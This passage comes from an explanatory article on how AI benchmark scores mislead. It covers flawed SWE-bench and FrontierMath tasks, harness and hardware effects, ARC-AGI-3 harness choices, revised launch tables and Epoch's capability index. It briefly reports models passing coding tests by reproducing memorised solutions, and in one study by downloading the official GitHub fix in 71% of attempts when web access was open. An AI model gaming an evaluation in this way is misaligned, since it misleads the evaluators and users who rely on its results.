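| Score if B passes 10 of the broken tasks from memory | 76 | 78 |

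The broken tasks limit even a perfect model to 80%, only 4 points above Model A's 76%, although A's score appears to leave 24 points of headroom. They also shrink the gap between the models from 10 points to 8. If B was trained on the original solutions and reproduces the function names that ten of the tests expect, it scores higher than A, even though A is better at programming.

Errors that affect both models equally can shrink a gap but won't usually reverse it. Suppose the grader rejects 24% of each model's correct work and accepts 8.5% of its wrong work. A model that really solves a share p of the tasks will then score, on average:

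score = 0.76p + 0.085(1 − p)

A perfect model would get 76%. A true gap of 10 points would appear as 6.75 points, and a tester would need more than twice as many tasks to detect it. Luck aside, the weaker model would come out ahead only if the errors favoured it, as they would if it copied solutions and its rival didn't. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* also says that flawed questions can promote weak models and penalise better ones.

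The highest achievable score on SWE-bench Verified is hard to determine. If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the maximum would be 83.6%, close to the record of 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that were supposed to be almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82, its overall score of 80.0% means it passed about 369 of the other 418 tasks, or 88%. That would leave more room for improvement on the sound tasks than a maximum of 83.6% suggests.

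### FrontierMath, corrected and kept

A benchmark can have a very high error rate and still rank models correctly. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, many of which would take a researcher hours or days. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed on June 12. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The models' ranking reportedly stayed broadly similar.

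Wrong answer keys can plausibly leave the ranking of models unchanged, because they affect most models in the same way. If the correct answer is 14 and the key has 12, good and bad models will both fail, and few will arrive at 12 by accident. Every model loses roughly the same proportion of its points, so the gaps between models shrink but their order stays the same. Coding tests are different, because a task can have many correct solutions and a strict test may favour a model that happens to write code like the original developer's.

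Secrecy probably helped as well, because Epoch AI has published only 12 of the problems, which makes it hard for models to memorise a wrong answer. But OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Even when a ranking stays broadly similar, two neighbouring models can swap places, which matters to someone choosing between them.

### Epoch AI's benchmark reviews

In October 2026, Epoch AI began to publish reviews of benchmarks, including other organisations' tests. Stewart (2026) writes in the newsletter *The Epoch Brief* that the reviews are meant to provide a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. In the newsletter's October 23 issue, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that, in one batch of reviews, Epoch AI labelled one benchmark "Verified", three "Flawed" and four "Not enough info". The counts indicate how common flaws are in general only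 if Epoch AI chose the benchmarks at random.

Without the "Not enough info" label, an unchecked benchmark can look as trustworthy as a checked one. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page gives this label to FrontierCode 1.1, which replaced DeepSWE in the coding index. One likely reason is that its maker, the AI company Cognition, keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't check them. Kim could audit DeepSWE for less than a dollar because Datacurve had published everything, but published tasks may end up in the next models' training data.

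### When the tests work but measure the wrong thing

Confirming that a benchmark's tasks are clear and that its tests grade them correctly doesn't establish that the benchmark measures what its users care about, a property researchers call construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of benchmark design led by Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford, recommends that benchmark makers define the ability they want to measure, measure only that ability, and justify the claim that their benchmark measures it.

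Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing FrontierCode* that earlier coding benchmarks test whether code works but not whether a project's maintainers would accept it. They cite experiments by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, in which models with high benchmark scores often produced changes that maintainers would have rejected. For FrontierCode, maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and set the standards. Cognition, which announced the benchmark, says this leads to 81% fewer grading errors than on other leading benchmarks. This is its own estimate, and elsewhere in the announcement it applies the figure only to incorrect work that passes.

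In one task, the model has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. Users would see the right message, but if a developer later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line would go there. This solution would pass a test of the program's behaviour, but FrontierCode rejects it.

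The two kinds of test can also favour different models. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 by 16 points on DeepSWE, which tests behaviour. On FrontierCode's 50 hardest tasks, the slightly newer Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The change in ranking may come partly from the newer version of Claude or from chance, because 50 tasks is a small sample. But both results could be right, and a team that needs a quick prototype and a team that will have to maintain its code for ten years might reasonably choose different models.

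An auditor who cared only about behaviour could call FrontierCode's warning test too narrow, like the pylint test that required a function called get_annotation. The maintainers would reply that they also asked for code that is easy to change later. Having more engineers review the task wouldn't settle the disagreement, because they would first have to agree on what the benchmark is for.

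## What changes when the same model is tested differently

Even when a benchmark has clear tasks and accurate graders, the tester has to decide how each model will attempt them. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, that decision can change which of two models comes first. The data company Snorkel AI lists scores for the same models in Terminus 2, the harness from Terminal-Bench's own team, and in the coding programs that the models' makers supply:

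| Model | Terminus 2 | Maker's own program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.9% ± 2.5 | 65.8% ± 2.7 (Gemini CLI) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% ± 2.7 | 68.9% ± 2.8 (Claude Code) |

Gemini leads Claude by 7.8 points when both run in the Terminus 2 harness. When each model runs in its maker's harness, Claude leads by 3.1 points, which is within the margin of error. A claim that one model beats another is therefore about two configurations, each consisting of a model, a harness, an effort setting, hardware, a time limit and a number of attempts. The effect of changing the harness may not carry over to the next version of a model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 65.6% in Terminus 2 and 65.8% in Gemini CLI.

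### How much the harness matters

Estimates of the harness effect range from almost nothing to more than 30 points. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 attempts. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a harness built for software work beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that, on the same leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with the software harness and 34% with the general-purpose one, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. On the full SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found smaller effects, up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

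Few of these comparisons include a rerun of the same configuration, so readers can't tell how much of a gap is due to chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line. They also repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as a rerun, while changing the model changed 26%.

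Four of the models attempted 445 easier tasks. On these, Liu and Han could show that eight of twelve differences between harnesses were no larger than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points.

There were exceptions. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. OpenCode probably did worse with Qwen because, unlike Claude Code, it doesn't ask the model to continue when a reply reaches the maximum length. Thirty-four of OpenCode's attempts ended at that limit, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit increased its passes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, though chance could explain the improvement.

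The large and small estimates are compatible if a harness matters most when it fails to give the model something it needs. Liu and Han compared finished products that many programmers use, which give a model broadly what it needs to fix a bug. They also cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% when its connection to the benchmark was minimal and 73.4% when it was complete. A 30-point gap between harnesses may therefore mean that one of them is badly suited to the test.

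Scores usually differ more between models than between harnesses. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which pools results from many agent benchmarks, the range across models was 5.2 times the range across harnesses. But the models included weak ones as well as strong ones. The top three or four models may be only two points apart, so a harness effect of 5 points is enough to decide their order.

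Testers also change their own setups. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the harness, computing environment and token limits for its SWE-bench Verified runs, then re-ran the most important models and reported that scores improved "significantly". Because all three changed at once, readers can't tell from the re-run which one was responsible. Someone who compared a January score with a March score could have mistaken the upgrade for progress in the models.

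Internet access also matters. When Liu and Han first ran their tests with the web available, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. They discarded those results and disabled internet access. Epoch AI also blocks network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the solution.

### Hardware, attempts and effort

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares one Claude model's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, using the same harness, under six settings that differed only in the computer's resources. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory, and the most generous had no limit. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting.

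Giving the model up to three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes, and the score stayed within the noise. Beyond three times, the score rose by almost 4 points because the model could use methods that had been impossible before. On one task, which requires fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a large set of data science tools and, under a strict limit, run out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and finish. Raising the limit therefore shifts the advantage from economical models to those that make good use of heavy tools.

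On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, providing five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0. It also gave every task an eight-hour limit, so that frontier models almost never run out of time.

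The number of attempts can change a score even more. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If Sol had an independent 55.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved about 96% within four. It gained much less because it kept failing the same tasks. Comparing one model's single attempt with another's best of four would be misleading, but a table with both figures for each model shows how much retries help.

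A tester can't assume that the highest reasoning setting gives the highest score. Kapoor and colleagues compared a lower and a higher effort setting in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and the higher setting brought no improvement in 21 of them. This is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because "high" effort for the Claude models in the study meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. Noise in individual runs could also easily have hidden a small real benefit.

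### The ARC-AGI-3 row

OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra includes ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how efficiently a player completes the games compared with people. OpenAI lists Astra at 99.9%, Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, but Astra played in a different harness from the other two.

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, has a Standard harness that is the same for every company. The model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features from the model's maker. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories into summaries. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's score and the total cost of the test in both (costs rounded to the nearest $100):

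| Effort setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2% come from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the fair comparison with Sol is therefore Astra's 62.7%, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage used 99.9%. Using 62.7% also shrinks Astra's lead over Opus 5 from about 70 points to 32.5, which is still very large and far more than noise could produce.

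Five weeks before the Astra launch, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the memory features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. In the official harness, Sol had lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again. It also lost its earliest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI could have included a Sol result with these settings in the launch table. If the tripling carried over to the hidden games that ARC Prize uses for its rankings, Sol would have scored about 22%.

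A footnote in the launch table discloses that Astra used OpenAI's harness. It describes the change as two settings that match real-world use better and don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. This defence is reasonable because any developer can switch those settings on, and the resulting score may be more relevant to someone choosing a product. But then rivals should also be tested with their best settings. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own software, and Astra would have no lead if the table included that figure.

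ARC Prize has good reason to keep the Standard harness as well, because people who know a game can build its solution into a handmade harness. In one test that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as measuring different things, so it labels their results and reports them separately. It also runs each configuration only once, so the difference between Astra's scores of 99.9% at high effort and 98.6% at maximum effort may be noise.

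### The other rows

Astra leads every outside rival in 21 of the 27 rows that include one, loses in five and ties in one. The losses include Humanity's Last Exam and both of Artificial Analysis' combined indexes, so OpenAI didn't simply remove unfavourable results. Several of the leads are tiny, such as 0.3 points on DeepSWE and 0.7 on the web-search test BrowseComp.

The table reports the highest score at any effort setting, which adds a small upward bias. Suppose a model is equally good at six settings and the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points. The best of the six scores will on average be 1.9 points above the model's true level. A rival with only one score on a public leaderboard doesn't get this advantage.

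The model names in OpenAI's comparison don't always show exactly what was tested. The scores for Claude Fable on ExploitGym, a hacking test, and ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding items on a screen, come from Claude Mythos, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. On HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 answered the questions that Fable 5.1 refused. OpenAI's own scores come from its research environment or its API, and it warns that ChatGPT may give slightly different output. OpenAI discloses these details in footnotes, but few people who see only a chart on social media will read them.

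In a few rows, Astra scored at or near the maximum. It scored 100.0% on ExploitBench, 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where the scores are consistent with a test of 41 problems, of which Astra missed one. These rows show that Astra beat its predecessor, which scored 78.5% on ExploitBench and 83.0% on FrontierMath, but they can't show how far ahead Astra is or whether the next model is better.

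OpenAI repeatedly changed its evaluation results after publishing them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's page from launch day. Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. OpenAI's page later showed 87.8% again. On 41 problems, those scores correspond to 36, 32, 34 and 36 correct answers. Astra's rate on an internal hallucination test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Some changes helped rivals, such as Claude Opus 5, whose HealthBench Professional score rose by almost two points.

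At least one revision seems to be a change of effort setting. The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which is ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published 99.9% matches the result at high effort. Another revision involves a limit on the number of turns. On a test with 20 recent flaws in web browser software, Sol scored 5.5% when it had to stop after 300 turns and 11.5% with looser limits. OpenAI replaced the lower figure with the higher one and later switched back.

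OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have a few points of noise and that its corrections gave the best estimate of each model's performance. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or re-running tests under different conditions to get a better score. The archived pages don't show which explanation is right. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI wasn't surprised by late changes, but wants companies to state what they changed in the test whenever they revise a score. Those details would have made these revisions much easier to judge.

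### When a score is missing

Claude Fable 5.1 was the highest-scoring rival on Artificial Analysis' index, but it appears in only 17 of OpenAI's 40 rows. OpenAI explains that it left both Fable models out of three biology and chemistry tests because they refused most of the questions, but it doesn't explain why those rows also lack Claude Opus 5 and Gemini. The rival columns are also empty, without explanation, in its long-document tests. Most of its alignment tests have the same unexplained gap, so the claim that Astra is the most aligned model is based largely on comparisons with OpenAI's own earlier model.

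A missing score doesn't always mean the company is hiding something. The ARC-AGI-3 row has no figure for Fable. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize had put models of that class at around 20%, and including that score would have made Astra look good.

Cost is another possible reason for a missing score. Kapoor and colleagues skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on one web-browsing benchmark because they expected the run to cost about $20,000. They gave that reason, but a company's launch table would normally just contain a dash. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* notes that an unreported score may mean the developer never ran the test, ran it without publishing the result, left it out for strategic reasons or thought it didn't apply, and the public record doesn't show which.

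Testers may give different reasons for dropping the same benchmark. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified because of contamination and broken tasks. Vals AI stopped running it on new models because it was saturated, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 97.00%. These reasons are hard to separate. Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers had found seriously flawed. Some of those passes may come from memory or copied fixes.

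### Score against cost

Buyers need to know what a score cost to achieve before they can use it to choose a configuration. The simplest way to compare score and cost is to plot each configuration with cost per task on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis. A configuration is beaten if another one scores higher at the same or lower cost, or costs less with the same or a higher score. Nobody who cares only about score and cost should choose a beaten configuration. The remaining configurations form the Pareto frontier, and choosing among them means deciding how much a higher score is worth.

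ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* has a plot of this kind, with a line joining each model's effort settings. Among Astra's twelve results, every Provider Adapter result scored higher and cost less than every Standard result. Within the Adapter, maximum effort scored higher and cost less than every other setting except high effort, which scored 1.3 points more and cost about $1,500 more. Turning reasoning off made the test more expensive. ARC Prize calculates the cost from the maker's retail token prices over the whole series of games, and a model that uses less reasoning on each move can still use more tokens in total.

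Kapoor and colleagues drew such plots for their nine benchmarks. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier, and the most expensive run was on it for only one benchmark. In one web-browsing comparison, two configurations scored within two points of each other, but one cost $171 and the other $1,577. On a science benchmark, o4-mini scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 30% at about five times the cost. GPT-5 is on the frontier there, but a buyer with thousands of routine analyses might well prefer o4-mini.

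A model's price per token is a poor guide to its cost per task, because models use different numbers of tokens. Astra's price per token is two and a half times Sol's, but TNW reports that it cost only 75% more per task in Artificial Analysis' tests, so it must have used roughly 30% fewer tokens. The two scored nearly the same on the firm's index, 61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for Sol, so Sol was clearly better value for work that resembles the index. For research at a command line, where Astra scored nearly three times as high, the extra cost could easily be worth it. A model with a lower price per token can also cost more per task. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion, so Sonnet would have to cost less than a third as much per token to be cheaper.

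The harness affects cost more consistently than it affects scores. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends 800. On Liu and Han's hardest tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. It solved slightly more tasks in Claude Code, 41 of 90 against 36, but that gap is too small to distinguish from chance. For Claude Opus 5.5, however, the average cost per attempt differed by less than 10% across the three harnesses.

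When models have similar scores, cost can be the reason to choose one over another. Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that Gemini 4 Neon, as a coding agent, scored about the same as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at roughly half the cost per task. If the scores are truly equal, Gemini 4 Neon is the better value on that test. If one of the Claude models is really two points better, a company has to decide whether two more successes in every hundred tasks are worth paying about twice as much. They might be if each failure takes an engineer an hour to repair.

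Plots of score against cost go out of date when prices change. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% after its release, which would move every o3 result sharply to the left. Kapoor and colleagues therefore also plotted scores against tokens, which put Claude Opus 4.1 on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks instead of one. Published token counts let readers recalculate the cost at current prices.

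Comparisons should also include time, for the same reason. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. These times come from simulations, and a busy service may be slower. Kapoor and colleagues distrusted their own time measurements because they had run so many tests at once that the model providers' usage limits caused delays.

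### Has the model become worse since launch?

Users often suspect that a model has declined since its release, and this can happen. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers change the model behind a name without notice, and that the same name can refer to versions compressed to different degrees. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosting companies, some of which cut answers short or returned errors. In one case OpenRouter, which relayed the requests, didn't pass the correct effort setting to the host, so a model performed the same at all three effort levels.

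Outsiders usually can't check what a company has changed in a model. After a Stanford study reported changes in ChatGPT's performance, one of the researchers told Fortune (2023) that these were "black-box models" and that nobody outside the company could tell how the model or its training data had changed. Outsiders can only give the model the same tasks again and compare the results.

Scores vary between runs even when nothing has changed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. The score of an unchanged configuration varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs, with a standard deviation above 1.5 points. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, one run at launch and another a month later must differ by more than 4 points to be convincing evidence of a change. With ten runs at each date, the threshold falls to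 about 1.3 points.

Frequent checks create false alarms, as does a launch table with many rows. Liu and Han found a similar case. In their first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set of tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap, but it was no longer significant when they combined the two runs.

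One user's experience is even noisier. In Liu and Han's reruns of the hardest tasks, about one outcome in eight changed with the same model in the same harness. So if a user remembers a model fixing a certain kind of bug in October and sees it fail in November, that single failure is very weak evidence of decline.

The software around the model may also have changed. Liu and Han cite a study in which popular coding harnesses had more than two releases a day. Over 35 consecutive releases of one harness, a fixed model's score didn't improve significantly, but its token use nearly doubled. A user would have noticed higher bills and might have blamed the model. Anthropic has seen scores vary with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when they are busy, though it hasn't measured the effect formally.

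A tester who wants to detect a real decline needs several runs on different days of launch week, and must use the same tasks, harness version and hardware in later runs. It also helps to run an open model on the tester's own computers as a control. If both models' scores fall, the test set-up is the more likely cause. Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions to show when old results remain valid. If the first number changes, testers must run the models again. If the second changes, they only need to regrade stored attempts, and if the third changes, they can still use the old scores.

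## Combined indexes and head-to-head ratings

A launch table usually has gaps because evaluators run few models on all the same tests, and the easier tests stop separating models as scores approach the maximum. Evaluators can get around both problems by pooling many weak comparisons. Some estimate a single capability score for each model from its results on dozens of benchmarks. Others collect votes on which of two models did better and turn the votes into ratings. Evaluators can then compare two models that share no test or reference model, as long as comparisons with other models connect them.

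### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) places models and benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out its method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. A model's expected score follows the same logistic curve as in item response theory:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

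A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. How quickly scores rise with capability depends on how varied the tasks are. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. A model has to gain about 13 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is better at separating models near 145, while WeirdML stays useful for longer as models improve. By the formula, a model at 170 should score 99.4% on ARC-AGI and 88% on WeirdML. Four more points of capability would add 0.3 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 3 on WeirdML.

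A toy example shows how the linking works. Model A has a score only on an easy test, model C only on a hard one, and model B on both. Both tests have a slope of 0.1 and A's capability is set at 130 to keep the arithmetic short.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken | 130 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 150 |
| C | not taken | 73% | 170 |

1. A scored 50% on the easy test, so the test's difficulty equals A's capability, 130.
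2. B scored 88% on the easy test. Solving the formula for C − D gives ln(0.88 / 0.12) / 0.1, or 20 points, which puts B at 150.
3. B scored 27% on the hard test, as a model 10 points below its difficulty should. The hard test's difficulty is therefore 160.
4. C scored 73% on the hard test, which puts C 10 points above its difficulty, at 170.

C is 40 points above A, although they have no test in common. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 98% for C on the easy test and about 5% for A on the hard one.

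This result depends entirely on B. Suppose B's training data had included some of the easy test's answers, and B would otherwise have scored 73%. Then B belongs at 140, the hard test at 150 and C at 160. Correcting B's score lowers C by 10 points, even though C never took the easy test.

The real index has many such connections, so one bad score distorts the results less. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with three scores or fewer. They estimated every capability, difficulty and slope at once by choosing the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the actual ones.

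The scale is arbitrary. Adding ten points to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 174 means only that a model is 24 points above GPT-5, a little more than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Ho and colleagues checked their scale against METR's time horizon, which measures the longest tasks, in human working time, that a model can do reliably. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The combined scale predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Pooling therefore seems to predict another measure better than a typical single test does.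 Both measures rise as models get newer, though, so some agreement is easy to achieve. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* also warns that the two may share measurement errors.

### Scores in late 2026

Stewart and two colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index when Anthropic released it in November 2026. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. GPT-6.2 Astra came out a week later and roughly tied with Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names these two models as the index's leaders, though they did not do equally well on Epoch AI's own work.

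A tie at 174 is only a tie to within a few points. Epoch AI published these 90% intervals for earlier models, using data from September 1, 2026:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |

The intervals tend to widen as scores move away from GPT-5's, which has no interval because it is fixed. GPT-5.2's interval is 3.4 points wide and Claude Fable 5's is 6.4. For a score of 174, the margin is probably at least 3 points either way. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so 3 points equals about two and a half months of progress.

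In November, Epoch AI replaced Ho and colleagues' method, which looked for the single best set of values, with a Bayesian one that produces thousands of plausible sets. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) presents the change as a way to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. The probability that one model is more capable than another is the share of sets in which it ranks higher. For GPT-6 Astra, that probability was 72% against Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% against Claude Fable 5.1.

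Such a probability is more useful than a check for overlapping intervals. If the hardest benchmarks turn out to be easier than Epoch AI thought, every top model's score falls together, so their intervals can overlap a lot while their order stays nearly certain. The probability also shows how weak some leads are. At 72%, there is still a 28% chance that Opus 5.5 is the more capable model, even if the index's assumptions hold.

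### Why the same model gets a new score

Published ECI values change even when the model doesn't. Lee reported an ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra at its launch in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By November, it was 169. ProPakistani reported 161 for Claude Fable 5 in June, and the September data lists it at 162.5.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that every new result can slightly change every model's score, because the index estimates all the scores together. New benchmarks probably cause some of the largest changes. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them yet. When stronger models are released, the difficulty estimates improve and the scores that depend on them change. The switch to the Bayesian method changed scores by only about 1 point on average for models stronger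 than GPT-4, so it may not account for all of GPT-6 Astra's rise.

Perfect scores are also a problem because, in the formula, only an infinitely capable model reaches 100%. Epoch AI therefore replaces a perfect score with 99.9% before fitting. On a test with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99.9% puts a model 69 points above the test's difficulty, while 99% would put it 46 points above. Tim H (2026) criticises the new version for this sensitivity in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. A model's other results move its estimate back towards a sensible value, and Epoch AI includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

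Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index changes more abruptly, because the firm replaces tests and issues a new version. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) describes the index as a composite of about ten evaluations and notes that benchmarks shift to new topics every 12 to 18 months. The firm also revises individual tests. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Claude Fable 5 at 1,932 on GDPval-AA, its test of professional work. On version 2 of that test, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Fable 5.1 at 1,853 and reported that this was 130 points above Fable 5, so Fable 5's version 2 rating was about 1,723.

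| Model and measure | Earlier value | Later value | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ECI | 166 (September) | 169 (November) | New results and a new fitting method |
| Claude Fable 5, ECI | 161 (June) | 162.5 (September) | New results |
| Claude Fable 5, GDPval-AA | 1,932 (June) | about 1,723 (September) | New version of the test |
| GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis index | 61.2 (September) | about 57 (November) | New version of the index |

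GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 62 on version 5 of the index in November. Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 65 on an earlier version in September, at less than its highest effort setting. Someone who read these scores as one series would conclude that the second-best model in November was worse than a model from two months earlier. To compare scores across two versions, a reader needs models that were scored on both, just as model B connected the two tests in the toy case. GPT-6 Astra's score fell by about 4 points when the version changed, but other models' scores may have fallen by more or less.

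*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides language models into three eras and uses a different set of benchmarks for each, on the grounds that every benchmark is a product of its time. Comparisons within an era are easy to understand, but without a continuous series, this method can't show how far a 2026 model is ahead of one from 2023, which the ECI is designed to estimate.

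A long series also lets readers compare a new model with the trend as well as its rivals. Extending Epoch AI's trend line from early September gives about 166 for the second half of that month, which is almost exactly what GPT-6 Astra scored at launch. For mid-November the line gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval up to 174, so Fable 5.2's score was more surprising. Part of the surprise comes from the refit, which had already raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 3 points.

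### What one number hides

GPT-6 Astra's launch score put it 2 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall. Lee's breakdown gives Astra a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 has 167. To calculate these scores, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates the models' capabilities using only one field's results. A mathematics score of 170 means Astra does as well on mathematics tests as a model with a general score of 170 would be expected to. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that these scores can't show which field is improving faster, because the method scales every field's scores to rise at the same overall pace.

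A 3-point deficit in software is weak evidence by itself, since it rests on fewer benchmarks than the general score. But two other evaluators found a similar weakness in Astra's successor. Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on GDPx, which has 206 tasks in 11 professional fields, but called it bad at software engineering. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5 points on the Intelligence Index but none on the Coding Agent Index. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2 points on the Intelligence Index but lost 3 on the Coding Agent Index, mainly because it more often omitted key facts when answering questions about code. A programmer who upgraded because of the Intelligence Index score might have ended up with a worse assistant.

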